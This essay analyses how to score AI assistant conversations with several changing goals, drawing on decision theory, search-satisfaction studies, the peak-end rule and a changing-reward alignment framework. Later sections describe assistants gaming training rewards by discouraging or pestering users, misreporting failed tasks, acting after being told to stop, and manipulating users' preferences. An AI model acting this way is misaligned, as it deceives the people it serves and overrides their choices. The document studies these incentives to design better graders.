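A weighted sum gives the wrong score when the value of one goal depends on another, however well the weights are chosen. Suppose a traveller needs a flight and a hotel, and either is useless without the other. With weights of 0.5 each, an assistant that books only the hotel scores 0.5 for something she can't use. No other weights can reproduce the all-pass rule she needs, because scoring each booking alone at 0 would require both weights to be 0, and then booking both would also score 0.

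In multi-attribute utility theory, the branch of decision theory that deals with such trade-offs, scores for separate goals can be added only if the goals are *preferentially independent*, meaning that how the user ranks the possible results for some goals doesn't depend on what happens with the rest. The condition fails if, for example, she prefers a good hotel to none when she has a flight but doesn't care when she has no flight. If the condition holds for every group of goals, and at least three goals matter to her, her preferences can be written as a sum with one term per goal. Two goals need a slightly stronger condition. The weighted formula also assumes that equal improvements on a goal are equally valuable, so that going from 0.2 to 0.4 is worth as much as going from 0.8 to 1.

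Averaging a weighted sum over many users also requires *additive independence*, which means that users care how often each goal succeeds but not which goals succeed together. Suppose assistant F books both the flight and the hotel for half its users and neither for the other half, while assistant G books only the flight for half its users and only the hotel for the other half. Each goal succeeds half the time with both assistants, so any weighted sum gives both an average of 0.5. But half of F's users can travel and none of G's can. Walker and colleagues assumed additive independence for PARADISE, but noted that later data might contradict it and that the formula might then need extra terms for combinations of goals.

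Richardson and Khan describe a milder dependence in health. Difficulty walking matters a great deal to someone who is otherwise well, but may matter less to someone too depressed to want to go out. The Lisbon conversation has a similarly mild dependence, because if the office worker's manager refuses the Friday off, she loses the first day of her trip and a plan for that day is no use to her.

The simplest fix is to merge goals that depend heavily on each other. The grader can treat the flight and hotel as one goal and multiply their outcomes, which gives F an average of 0.5 and G an average of 0. The merged goal then gets one weight, like each of the user's other goals. If goals depend on each other only mildly, the sum is probably close enough.

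### Asking early and asking late

Importance can also change during a conversation. Suppose the office worker rates each goal out of 10 as she raises it. She gives Lisbon 7, because she has looked forward to it for months, and the email 2. When the friend's message arrives, she is annoyed about the change and gives Porto only 1. Dividing each rating by the total gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

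By the end of the conversation, she has changed her mind and now prefers Porto. If the grader asks her for weights only at that point, she gives Lisbon a weight of 0, the email 0.3 and Porto 0.7.

| When she gives the weights | Lisbon, email, Porto | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As she raises each goal | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| At the end | 0, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.6 |

A wins by a wide margin with the first set of weights, and B wins by a wide margin with the second, although the same person supplied both sets and the assistants' work is unchanged. Small errors in the weights wouldn't reverse either result. If the email's weight stays at 0.2, A leads when Lisbon's weight is above 0.5, B leads when Porto's is above 0.52, and C leads in between.

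Each way of asking has a flaw, apart from the question of which moment's wishes should take priority. Ratings given along the way aren't fully comparable, because she rated Lisbon before she knew there would be an email or a change of city. At the end she can compare all three goals at once, but by then she has seen the results. A user who received a poor email may decide she never cared much about it, which would raise the score of the assistant that wrote it. To avoid this, the grader could ask her to weight the whole list again each time she adds or changes a goal, before the assistant replies. But in the Lisbon conversation, the last of these weightings would come just after the friend's message, while she was still annoyed about Porto.

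## Weighting later goals more heavily

Instead of asking the office worker for weights, a grader can give more weight to the goals she raised later. In the simplest version, each goal counts r times as much as the one before it, so three goals have weights of 1, r and r². With r = 1, all goals count equally. As r grows, the score approaches the outcome of the final goal alone, and as r falls towards 0, it approaches the outcome of the first.

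There are two reasons to set r above 1. First, later goals may show better what the user wants, because she knows more by the time she raises them. Second, users may rate a whole conversation mostly by how it ended, in which case giving later goals more weight will predict their ratings better. This second reason depends on how users remember conversations, which researchers can test.

### Growing weights in the Lisbon conversation

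With weights of 1, r and r², the three scores are:

A = (1 + 0.5r) / (1 + r + r²)

B = (0.4r + r²) / (1 + r + r²)

C = 0.6

B beats C when its score is above 0.6. Multiplying both sides by 1 + r + r² and collecting terms gives:

0.4r + r² > 0.6 + 0.6r + 0.6r²

0.4r² − 0.2r − 0.6 > 0

2r² − r − 3 > 0

(2r − 3)(r + 1) > 0

Since r is positive, r + 1 is too, so B leads when r is above 1.5. The same steps for A and C give 6r² + r − 4 < 0, so A leads when r is below about 0.74. C leads between the two values.

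| r | Weight shares (Lisbon, email, Porto) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 0.714 | 0.257 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.467 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.21, 0.32, 0.47 | 0.368 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.14, 0.29, 0.57 | 0.286 | 0.686 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.08, 0.23, 0.69 | 0.192 | 0.785 | 0.6 |

Nothing in the transcript tells a grader whether r should be 1.4 or 1.6, but C wins with 1.4 and B with 1.6.

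A value of r that seems moderate in a short conversation can become extreme in a long one. With r = 2, the last goal gets more than half the weight, however many goals came before it. In a conversation with ten goals, the first goal gets 1/1,023 of the weight.

Success on a trivial last request can therefore hide a serious earlier failure. Suppose the office worker ends by asking whether it will rain in Porto, and all three assistants answer correctly. With r = 2, A's score rises from 0.286 to 0.667, although the office worker still has no plan for the trip. With equal weights, it would rise only from 0.5 to 0.625.

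### Later goals as evidence of what the user wants

The argument that later goals are better evidence works well for the move to Porto, because the office worker no longer needs the earlier plan.

This weighting works less well when she wants everything she asked for. If the trip stays in Lisbon, r = 2 gives the email twice the weight of the itinerary only because she thought of the email second. Such cases are probably common, since messages in *ThoughtTrace* extended an earlier task far more often than they revised one. People may also start with what matters most to them and leave smaller things for the end.

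A grader who knows which goals the user still wants doesn't need to guess from their order. When this is unclear from the transcript, the grader can fall back on weighting later goals more heavily. This method is crude because it leaves some weight on goals the user has replaced and takes weight from early goals that still matter.

### Ratings of search sessions

The closest tests of the claim about memory come from web search, where people often need several queries to find something and can rate both the queries and the whole session. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Designing Better Session Search Evaluation Metrics*, had people carry out complex searches in a laboratory and rate the documents, each query and the session. Session satisfaction was highly correlated with the most recent queries. In another laboratory study, *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search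 User Satisfaction*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2019) used hierarchical linear models, which account for several queries belonging to the same session, and found that session satisfaction correlated most strongly with the last query.

Another explanation, which has little to do with memory, is that people usually stop searching when they have found what they need or lost hope of finding it, so the last query often shows whether the search succeeded. The 2019 study also found that other queries in a session affect how satisfied people are with any one query, so a rating of the last query may already reflect what happened before it.

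The older way of scoring a session gives later queries less weight. Session discounted cumulative gain, or sDCG, is:

sDCG = sum over all queries of Gₘ / (1 + log_b m)

Here m is the query's position in the session, and Gₘ is the value of its results, with results lower on the page counting for less. The base b sets how quickly the weights fall. With b = 4, the first three queries have weights of 1, 0.67 and 0.56.

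*Cascade or Recency* (2020) proposed a family of recency-aware metrics. One of them, RS-DCG, keeps the old discount and multiplies it by a factor that favours the end:

RS-DCG = sum over all queries of e^(−λ(M − m)) × Gₘ / (1 + log_b m)

M is the number of queries in the session. The new factor is 1 for the last query and shrinks with each step back from it, faster when λ is larger. If λ is about 0.69, the factor halves with each step back, so three queries have factors of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying these by the old discount gives weights of 0.25, 0.33 and 0.56. With λ = 0, the formula is the same as sDCG.

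The sDCG weights, divided by their total, give C and A almost the same score for the Lisbon conversation, 0.6 and 0.599. The recency-aware weights put B slightly ahead of C, at 0.606 to 0.6.

The weights run in opposite directions because they represent different things. sDCG is based on the "cascade" hypothesis that searchers pay less attention to later queries. Jiang, Hassan Awadallah and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding and Predicting Graded Search Satisfaction*, justify the discount by effort, since a result is worth less if the user needed five queries to reach it. The recency factor represents how people judge the session when they look back. Both could be right, since a late success can take a lot of work and still leave a good impression. *Cascade or Recency* also found that the strength of both effects varied greatly with the difficulty and complexity of the task, and recommended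 different settings for different kinds of task, which makes a single r for all conversations hard to defend.

### How much recency adds

*Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation* (Chen, Dou and Mao, 2024) compared such metrics on 994 search sessions from a field study in China. The sessions averaged 3.4 queries, and the searchers had rated their own satisfaction. The study treated clicked results as relevant and used rank correlation to measure how well each metric ranked the sessions by satisfaction, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

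| Metric | Rank correlation with satisfaction |
|---|---|
| sDCG | 0.03 |
| sDCG divided by the number of queries | 0.31 |
| RS-DCG | 0.35 |
| NUM | 0.36 |

Most of the improvement comes from dividing by the number of queries. sDCG is a sum, so it tends to grow as a session gets longer, even if the session is long because the user is struggling. RS-DCG also limits this growth. If its recency factor halves at each step, the factors can't add up to more than 2. Some of its advantage over sDCG may therefore come from this limit rather than from people remembering the end of the session.

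NUM, the metric that Chen, Dou and Mao propose, compares a session with an ideal one in which every relevant document comes first. It gives less credit for useful text the later the user reaches it. It also accounts for the time between queries, which averages 206 seconds, by adding a proportional amount of blank text. Without the blank text, its correlation with satisfaction fell from 0.36 to 0.33. So a metric that penalises delay predicted satisfaction at least as well as one that gives more weight to the end of the session, though none of the metrics predicted it very well.

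Jiang and colleagues found even less need for weights that depend on position. Crowd workers, three per session, rated satisfaction with 476 Bing sessions from 1 to 5 and the results of each query from 0 to 2. The plain average of the query ratings correlated with satisfaction at 0.77, and a normalised version of sDCG at 0.75. The same workers supplied both sets of ratings, which probably raised the correlations, and they were judging other people's searches rather than recalling their own. The comparison also included no metric that favours later queries.

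The beginning of a session can also be informative. *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013) describes a Google study by Huffman and Hochster in which people searched for the information behind 200 real queries and then rated the session. Their satisfaction correlated strongly with the relevance of the results for the first query. However, the first query may also be the last one if a good result ends the search.

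These studies also mostly cover repeated attempts at one goal. Chen, Dou and Mao assume that the queries in a session serve one main need, and Jiang and colleagues divided their search logs so that each session served one. The findings therefore give graders of conversations little evidence about whether the office worker's rating would depend more on Porto than on the email.

### The peak-end rule

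According to the *peak-end rule* in psychology, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its final moment.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 male students put a hand in cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The other was the same, plus 30 seconds in which the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most of them still found painful, though less so. Given the choice of which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, including 17 of the 21 whose discomfort had clearly eased at the end.

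The choice breaks the rule that adding moments of misery should make an experience worse, which Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) call temporal monotonicity. On average, the students judged correctly which trial was longer, but they didn't use that knowledge when they chose.

Later research supports the peak-end rule. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from earlier studies. The peak and end together had a correlation of 0.58 with people's overall evaluations, and the effect of duration was close to zero. But the average of all the moments predicted the evaluations about as well as the peak and end did.

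The rule also gives only limited support to recency weights, because the peak can come at any point. Suppose the office worker's rating is the average of an assistant's worst outcome and its final outcome. A then scores 0, B 0.5 and C 0.6, so C wins. If the peak is the best outcome instead, A scores 0.5, B 1 and C 0.6, so B wins. The peak-end rule therefore favours B only if the peak she remembers is the excellent Porto plan rather than the useless page of Lisbon history.

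In *Evaluating Rules for Aggregating Satisfaction with Activity-travel Episodes*, Guo, Schwanen and colleagues (2022) compared ten ways to combine people's satisfaction with the parts of a day. A day of separate activities resembles a conversation with several goals more than exposure to cold water does. They asked 117 residents of a Beijing suburb how satisfied they were with each activity and journey on a weekday and a weekend day. The equal average explained 17.3% of the variation in life satisfaction, the last episode alone 9.8%, and the peak-end average 8.2%. But life satisfaction is a poor test of how people remember a particular day, and an average over many episodes may just be a steadier sign of how someone's life is going than any single episode.

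### A good average in a failed conversation

An example in *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) seems to support weighting later turns more heavily. A user asks an assistant for a cab to work, gives the time and hears that the ride will cost $50. The user says no and cancels. The assistant replies that it has confirmed the booking and charged the card. The three turns have ratings of 5, 5 and 1, which average 3.7, but the whole conversation has a rating of 1.

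Recency weights help only a little, since the weighted average is still 2.7 with r = 2. The last turn is also the worst, and it decides whether the user gets what they wanted, so the example can't show which of these facts produced the low rating. A grader who scores goals instead of turns avoids this problem. By the end, the user wanted no cab and no charge but got a cab and was charged for it, so the outcome is 0 for any value of r.

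The team also trained a model to predict users' ratings of whole conversations and to learn how much weight to give each turn. The data came from 3,129 Alexa conversations in which experts had rated the turns and users had rated the whole conversation. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.63 for an earlier model that used the average predicted turn rating. The new model differed in other ways too, so the improvement can't be attributed to the weights alone.

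The learned weights didn't simply increase towards the end. In one twelve-turn conversation, the user asks for the soundtrack of the film *Hustlers* and gets the wrong music. That turn and the next, about halfway through, had the highest weights, 0.090 each. The lowest weight was 0.073, and equal weights would have been 0.083 each. The model weighted failures somewhat more heavily, wherever they occurred, and otherwise stayed close to a plain average.

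### Predicting ratings or measuring service

Even if recency weights predicted ratings well, a grader would still have to decide whether predicting ratings is the aim. A company that wants to forecast which assistant its users will return to has a good reason to predict ratings, because people decide from memory what to use again, even when their memory is inaccurate. In the cold-water experiment, the students almost always chose the trial they remembered as easier.

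But a forecast of users' ratings is a poor measure of how well the assistant served them. Kahneman and colleagues call the preference for the longer trial "a mistake", since the students gained nothing from the extra pain. Users can also give high ratings when the assistant fails. In one example from Bodigutla and colleagues, not taken from a live system, the assistant fails to book a restaurant and suggests no alternative, but the user's rating is 4 out of 5. A score built to match that rating would be high despite the failure.

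*The signal is the ceiling* (2026) discusses a similar gap in surveys of fans who described practical problems but still rated the experience positively. It draws on the distinction between *experienced utility*, how good or bad something feels as it happens, and *remembered utility*, how people evaluate it afterwards. On this account, ratings from a language model that reads only the fans' comments should differ from the fans' own ratings in a predictable direction. For the same reason, a grader who notices every early failure in a transcript may rate the conversation differently from the user without being wrong.

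The two aims conflict most when an early goal fails. Suppose that after B's page of Lisbon history, the office worker spends an hour planning the trip by hand before her friend writes. The excellent Porto plan may leave her pleased with B, but she has still lost the hour. With equal weights, the missing Lisbon plan lowers B's score by a third of a point. With r = 2, it lowers the score by a seventh. The same failure on the last goal would lower it by four sevenths, even if it wasted less of her time.

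Chen, Dou and Mao found a similar conflict when they compared different rankings of search results for the same sessions. They checked whether each metric preferred the ranking that let the user reach the last clicked document sooner. Where sDCG and RS-DCG disagreed, sDCG matched this standard in 84% of cases and RS-DCG in 62% (some ties presumably counted for both). They conclude that recency helps estimate satisfaction but makes a metric less intuitive. Their standard assumes that sooner is better, which is reasonable for someone trying to finish a search.

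A company that needs a forecast should estimate r from its users' ratings instead of choosing it in advance. It could fit r on some conversations, then check whether the fitted value predicts ratings of the rest better than r = 1 does. Ideally, the order of the goals would vary at random, because users may otherwise save their hardest or least important requests for last. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) has users' satisfaction scores for single turns of real conversations with AI. Such scores, together with the outcome of each goal and a rating of the whole conversation, would allow a direct test of the weighting on assistants.

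The forecast should then stay separate from the score for service. If B's users give it high ratings while its early answers keep failing, the company needs to know both. Training B on the forecast alone would do little to improve those answers, because a good ending would make up for most of the amount they lower the forecast.

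## Penalising goals the user gave up on

A good ending can hide an early failure even when the grader ignores the order of the goals. Suppose two users each ask an assistant to fix a spreadsheet formula and then summarise a report. Assistant P gets the formula wrong three times, the user says "forget it", and P then writes a good summary. Assistant Q fixes the formula but writes a useless summary. If the grader scores only the goals each user still wants at the end, it doesn't count P's formula, so P scores 1 and Q scores 0.5. Both assistants did one task out of two, but P scores higher because its user gave up on the task it failed.

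If the grader counts the formula as a failure, both score 0.5. Another way to close the gap is to keep the formula out of the average but subtract a penalty for it:

S = (mean outcome of the still-wanted goals) − λ × (total shortfall on the abandoned goals)

The shortfall on a goal is 1 minus its outcome at the moment the user dropped it, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the user has no goals left at the end, the mean counts as 0. With this penalty, P scores 1 − λ and Q still scores 0.5, so Q scores higher than P when λ is above 0.5.

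With λ at 0.5 the two tie, just as they do when the formula counts as a failure. But the two methods agree only because the conversation is so short. If P had also done eight other tasks well, counting the formula as a failure would give it 0.9, while the penalty would still give it 0.5. The penalty takes off the same amount for each abandoned goal, however much else went well. The total penalty also triples if an annotator splits the abandoned goal into three.

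In the Lisbon conversation, the only abandoned goal is the Lisbon itinerary. The shortfall on it is 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.4 for C, which gives:

A = 0.25

B = 0.7 − λ

C = 0.6 − 0.4λ

C passes B when λ is above 1/6, and A passes C when λ is above 0.875.

| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

These penalties are hard to justify, because none of the assistants caused the office worker to give up on Lisbon. B's page of Lisbon history was a real failure, which is a reason to count every goal but not to penalise B for the worker's change of plan.

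### Why the user dropped the goal

The same problem can arise with P. Suppose its user needed the spreadsheet for a meeting with a client, and the client cancels the meeting after P's first attempt fails. The user drops the formula and asks for the summary. The outcomes are again 0 and 1, so P gets the same penalty as before, although it might have fixed the formula on the second try. The shortfall therefore depends partly on when the client cancelled.

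If the user cancels a goal only after the assistant's third failed attempt, the failure is harder to excuse, since the assistant has already wasted the user's time. But an assistant that succeeds on the fourth attempt has wasted just as much time. A grader who wants to penalise lost time should therefore count the failed attempts on every goal, including the goals the assistant eventually met.

Outcomes alone can't distinguish a goal the user gave up on from one the user withdrew, so someone has to record why the user dropped it. Existing labels often don't make this distinction. In *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), the instructions for a model that detects failing dialogues use one label for users who "could not or did not want to continue". *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026), which searches the logs of AI agents for unhappy users, lists leaving the session as an explicit sign of dissatisfaction,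 alongside a thumbs-down. Piskala and colleagues sort AIDA's failures into seven causes, all of them faults or limits of the assistant, so there is no category for an employee whose plans changed.

A survey in *Tasks, Time, and Tools* (2024) is a better model. Respondents could tick several reasons for stopping a piece of online research, such as an interruption, a more urgent task, running out of energy, or having seen most of the good results. This is sensible, since a user may run out of energy partly because the results were poor.

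### Scaling the penalty by the likely cause

When the cause is unclear, a judge can estimate the probability p that the assistant's work made the user drop the goal. The penalty then becomes:

λ × (sum of p × shortfall over the abandoned goals)

If the user says "forget it" after three failures, p might be 0.9. P then scores 1 − 0.9λ, and Q scores higher when λ is above about 0.56. If the user mentions a cancelled meeting, p might be 0.05, and λ would have to exceed 10. In general, Q scores higher only when λ is above 0.5/p, so when p is below 0.5, P scores higher for every λ up to 1.

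This method can give the right average even when it is wrong about single conversations. If ten conversations like P's each have p = 0.7, and the assistant was the cause in seven of them, the penalties add up to 7λ, the same total as if the grader knew every cause. Rounding each 0.7 up to 1 would give 10λ.

The probabilities have to be accurate for each assistant separately, though. Users of a charming assistant may say "never mind, thanks" after the same failure that makes other users swear. A judge who takes politeness as a sign that the user withdrew the goal will penalise the charming assistant too little.

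Judges may also infer why the user gave up on a goal from the quality of the work. Suppose the office worker never mentions her friend and only writes "make it Porto instead". A judge might reasonably suspect that B's useless answer put her off Lisbon, and set p at 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. B then scores 0.7 − 0.3λ and C scores 0.6 − 0.04λ, so C passes B when λ is above about 0.38. The true p is 0 for both, so B should score higher for any λ.

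### How well people and models judge the cause

The closest evidence comes from web search. In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) introduced the term "good abandonment" for cases where people leave a results page without clicking because the page answered their question. They sampled Google queries with no click and no further query within 24 hours. They judged that a results page could have answered from 19% of these queries on computers in Japan to 55% on phones in the United States. These figures are upper bounds, because they depend on what an ideal page could have shown.

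In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges at Microsoft reviewed video recordings of whole search sessions and found that 53.2% of 1,895 abandoned queries had succeeded. The sample overrepresents difficult sessions, so the share in ordinary traffic may differ, but treating every silent exit as a failure would still be badly wrong.

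In a conversation, however, good abandonment counts as a goal the assistant met, so a grader can learn little from it about goals the user withdrew. Those are closer to a third group in *Leaving So Soon?* (2012), abandonments that had nothing to do with satisfaction. *Leaving So Soon?* surveyed searchers and also asked them for their reasons as they left, and one in five abandonments fell into this group. A judge who has to choose between "satisfied" and "gave up" cannot label them correctly.

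Even the simpler choice between satisfied and unsatisfied is difficult. Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, showed judges an abandoned query, a screenshot of the results, and the queries before and after it. The first two judges agreed 73% of the time on whether the user was satisfied, with a kappa of 0.46. A classifier that used scrolling and reading times was 75% accurate. Hwang and colleagues' model had a balanced accuracy of 0.68 on abandoned queries, where guessing gives 0.5. The rule it replaced scored 0.45.

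A chat transcript has no scrolling data, but it does have the user's words. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled turns in which users rephrased a request, complained, corrected the assistant or praised it. Two annotators agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.74 for positive, negative or no feedback and 0.60 for the detailed types. GPT-4o-mini did much worse on whole conversations. Only 61% of the turns it marked as feedback were feedback, and it found 36% of the actual feedback turns. Newer models may well do better, as GPT-4o-mini is small and now old.

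Recognising a complaint doesn't show why the user dropped a goal. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), participants reported failure in 30.0% of conversations with follow-up prompts and 12.0% of those without. Follow-ups are therefore a warning sign, but most conversations with them don't fail.

Early exits are ambiguous too. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 coding sessions with the lowest success ratings and found that one of the most common patterns was users interrupting and ending the session before the agent had delivered anything useful. Some of these users may have seen the agent going wrong, and others may have left for unrelated reasons. According to *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people interrupt agents that are stuck in a loop, but they also take over to prevent mistakes they couldn't undo.

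Judges disagree about why an assistant failed even when they know that it did. Piskala and colleagues report that human reviewers and models differed on the cause in 17% of cases. Zhao and colleagues planted faults in 60 artificial agent logs, and their system found the faulty step 72.7% of the time. Deciding whether the assistant or an outside event made the user give up is probably harder, because the transcript may contain no trace of the event.

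Suppose a judge correctly identifies why a user dropped a goal three times in four. Users of one assistant give up on 10 goals out of every 100, users of another give up on 20, and both groups withdraw 20 for their own reasons. The judge penalises the first assistant for 12.5 goals and the second for 20. The gap shrinks from 10 to 7.5, but the ranking is still correct. This works because both groups withdraw goals equally often, which random assignment makes likely. In a comparison between a travel assistant and a coding assistant, the one whose users change plans more often would be penalised more for those changes.

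Looking at a user's earlier abandonments could improve the labels, as *Context-Aware Web Search Abandonment Prediction* (2014) recommends. If someone has already dropped two goals after bad answers, a third dropped goal is probably also due to bad answers rather than an outside event such as a cancelled meeting. *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements* (2021) points out that a company can tune a classifier to make fewer false identifications or to miss fewer cases. For a penalty, it seems better to make fewer false identifications, even if some given-up goals then go unpenalised.

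Testers can also create conversations in which they know why the user gave up. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes simulated searchers who stop out of frustration after a set number of useless results, and others who stop once they have found enough. Similarly, one simulated chat user could give up after three failed attempts, while another drops the same goal at the same point because her meeting was cancelled, which she never mentions. If the judge gives both the same p, the transcript doesn't show why the user stopped, and only asking the user would help.

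A judge can't label a conversation that isn't in the log. Baumann and colleagues report a mean success rating of 73.2 out of 100 for the sessions they captured. They calculate that the mean would be 65.9 if 10% of all sessions were uncaptured, abandoned and scored zero, and 51.2 if 30% were.

### Acting on a withdrawn goal

An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and keep working on something the user no longer wants. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists agents that carry on after the user has tried to stop them as one type of failure. Suppose the office worker asks for a hotel room in Lisbon, then hears from her friend and tells the assistant not to book, but it books a non-refundable room anyway.

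Suppose a user tells the assistant to stop booking a room, but it books the room anyway. A grader who looks only at the finished work sees a perfect booking and gives it a shortfall of 0, while an assistant that obeyed her and stopped would have a shortfall of 1. Judging the goal at the moment she dropped it keeps the obedient assistant from scoring worse, but then both assistants get the same score and the unwanted booking is not penalised.

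Checkers sometimes fail agents for doing what the user asked. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users requested web tasks in their own words. One user, who was hiring a freelancer, wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent anything. The agent stopped before sending the offer, and the user rated it 5 out of 5, but the checker recorded a failure. Reworded requests scored lower than the originals in 1,230 cases, and in 11.2% of those the agent had stopped as the user asked.

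PersonaCUABench accepted a stop as correct only if the website showed that the agent had submitted nothing and a model found that the user had asked for a draft, a review or the chance to finish the task herself. Nobody hand-checked the resulting labels for why the agent stopped. Still, the first condition relies on a fact about the website, which is more reliable than a guess about the user's motives.

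The benchmark from Zou and colleagues doesn't test for this mistake. It counts extra actions, but its interruptions never invalidate progress the agent has already made, so the agent has nothing to undo.

One way to penalise booking the Lisbon room is to treat "don't book it" as a separate goal, with an outcome of 0 if the assistant books the room. But an assistant that doesn't book it then gets an outcome of 1 for doing nothing. C's two still-wanted goals each have an outcome of 0.6, so not booking the room would raise its average to 0.73.

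The grader can avoid this by separately subtracting μ × h, where μ sets the size of the deduction and h ranges from 0, when there is nothing to undo, to 1, when the user can't undo the damage. For example, h might be 0.2 for a room booking with free cancellation and 1 for a non-refundable one. The deduction seems worthwhile when an assistant can spend money, send messages or delete files. If the assistant only writes text, an unwanted paragraph wastes a few seconds of the user's time, which doesn't justify adding a second constant.

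Only work done after the user withdraws the goal should count against the assistant. If the assistant had already booked the room when the friend's message came, it did what the user wanted at the time. Cancelling the room is then a new goal, which the grader can score like any other.

### What each rule encourages

If the score is also used as a training reward, leaving out abandoned goals encourages an assistant to talk users out of difficult requests. Suppose an assistant can fix a hard formula 60% of the time and always writes a good summary. If it tries to fix the formula, it scores 1 when it succeeds and 0.5 when it fails, assuming the user leaves the goal open, so it averages 0.8. If it says the formula isn't worth the trouble and the user drops that goal, only the summary counts and it scores 1.

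With a penalty, discouraging the user scores 1 − λp, so trying scores higher when λp is above 0.2. If the judge detects that the assistant talked the user out of the goal, p is close to 1 and λ only has to be slightly above 0.2. But the judge can mistake tactful discouragement for the user's own decision. If p is 0.3, λ has to be above 0.67. The judge should also set p to 0 when the assistant correctly says that a task is impossible. Otherwise, the penalty will train the assistant to attempt impossible tasks instead of saying that they can't be done.

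The penalty also misses an assistant that hides its failures, because a user who believes the task succeeded has no reason to give up. PersonaCUABench recorded 205 failures, excluding requested stops, on tasks such as sending or booking something. Among these, the simulated users thought the task was done in 55% of cases where the agent's reply misreported the result and 41% of cases where the reply was accurate. The grader has to check the work itself, since a false report may be why the user hasn't given up.

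A large penalty also gives an assistant a reason to discourage the user from giving up a goal. Suppose B's outcome on the email was 0.4, and the office worker then learns that her office will close on Friday and she no longer needs to send it. Leaving Lisbon aside, B scores 1 − 0.6λ if she drops the email and 0.7 if she keeps it. When λ is above 0.5, B scores higher by persuading her to send the email just in case. A judge who knows about the closure would set p at 0, which removes this incentive, but the incentive would remain if the judge blamed B's poor draft.

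The same can happen when the user really is giving up. After she says "forget it", P could press her for a fourth attempt. If she agrees and P fails again, she may leave the formula open, and P scores 0.5 instead of 1 − λp. Once λp is above 0.5, P benefits from persuading her to continue even if it has no chance of success.

Counting a given-up goal as an ordinary failure, as in the first comparison of P and Q, avoids this. P scores 0.5 whether its user gives up on the formula or leaves it open, so it gains nothing by driving her away or by pestering her to stay. Goals that the user withdrew or replaced for her own reasons stay out of the average. When the cause is uncertain, the grader can calculate the score both ways and blend the two:

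S = p × (score with the goal counted) + (1 − p) × (score with the goal left out)

With p = 0.9, P scores 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. This version needs no λ, but it depends on p as much as the penalty does. With p = 0.3, the assistant that talks users out of hard formulas would score 0.85, which is still more than the 0.8 it would average by trying them.

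## Whose judgement counts when the user's wants change

An assistant that talks users out of hard formulas scores well only if the grader goes by what those users want at the end, because it failed to give them what they wanted at the start. Each scoring rule is based on the user's judgement at the start, at each moment, or at the end. In the Lisbon conversation, judging by the start favours A, judging by each moment favours C, and judging by the end favours B.

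Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a harder example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. If the assistant obeys, it breaks its promise to the earlier Alice, and if it refuses, it overrules the present one.

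They then suppose that the assistant's developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and that it learned that soothing her worries about health works better than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is sincerely content, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the first instruction.

### A model in which wants can change

A Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step, has one fixed reward function, which gives a number to each action and its result. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each *cognitive state* the person could be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change both the outside world and this state, so the system partly determines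 how the person will judge its later actions.

A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single way of acting is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Someone then has to decide which reward function counts. Let R_t(k) be the value that the person at time t puts on what happens at step k, with H steps numbered from 0. Three of the options are:

Initial reward = sum over all steps k of R_0(k)

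Real-time reward = sum over all steps k of R_k(k)

Final reward = sum over all steps k of R_H(k)

With initial reward, the person's evaluations at the start apply throughout. With real-time reward, she judges each step as it happens, and with final reward, she judges the whole conversation in retrospect.

Carroll and colleagues compare these using the example of a man called Bob. At each step, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to normal. Normal Bob values a step of conspiracy theories at −100, and converted Bob values it at +100. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0.

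With real-time reward, the first step gives −100 because Bob is still his normal self, and every later step gives +100. The total over H steps is −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100(H − 2), so converting Bob yields a positive total when there are more than two steps.

| Steps of conspiracy theories | Initial reward | Real-time reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | −200 | 0 | 200 |
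| 3 | −300 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | −1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

Final reward favours converting Bob even when there is only one step, because the converted Bob approves of what converted him. The total doesn't include the normal Bob's objection, so the system isn't penalised for overriding it.

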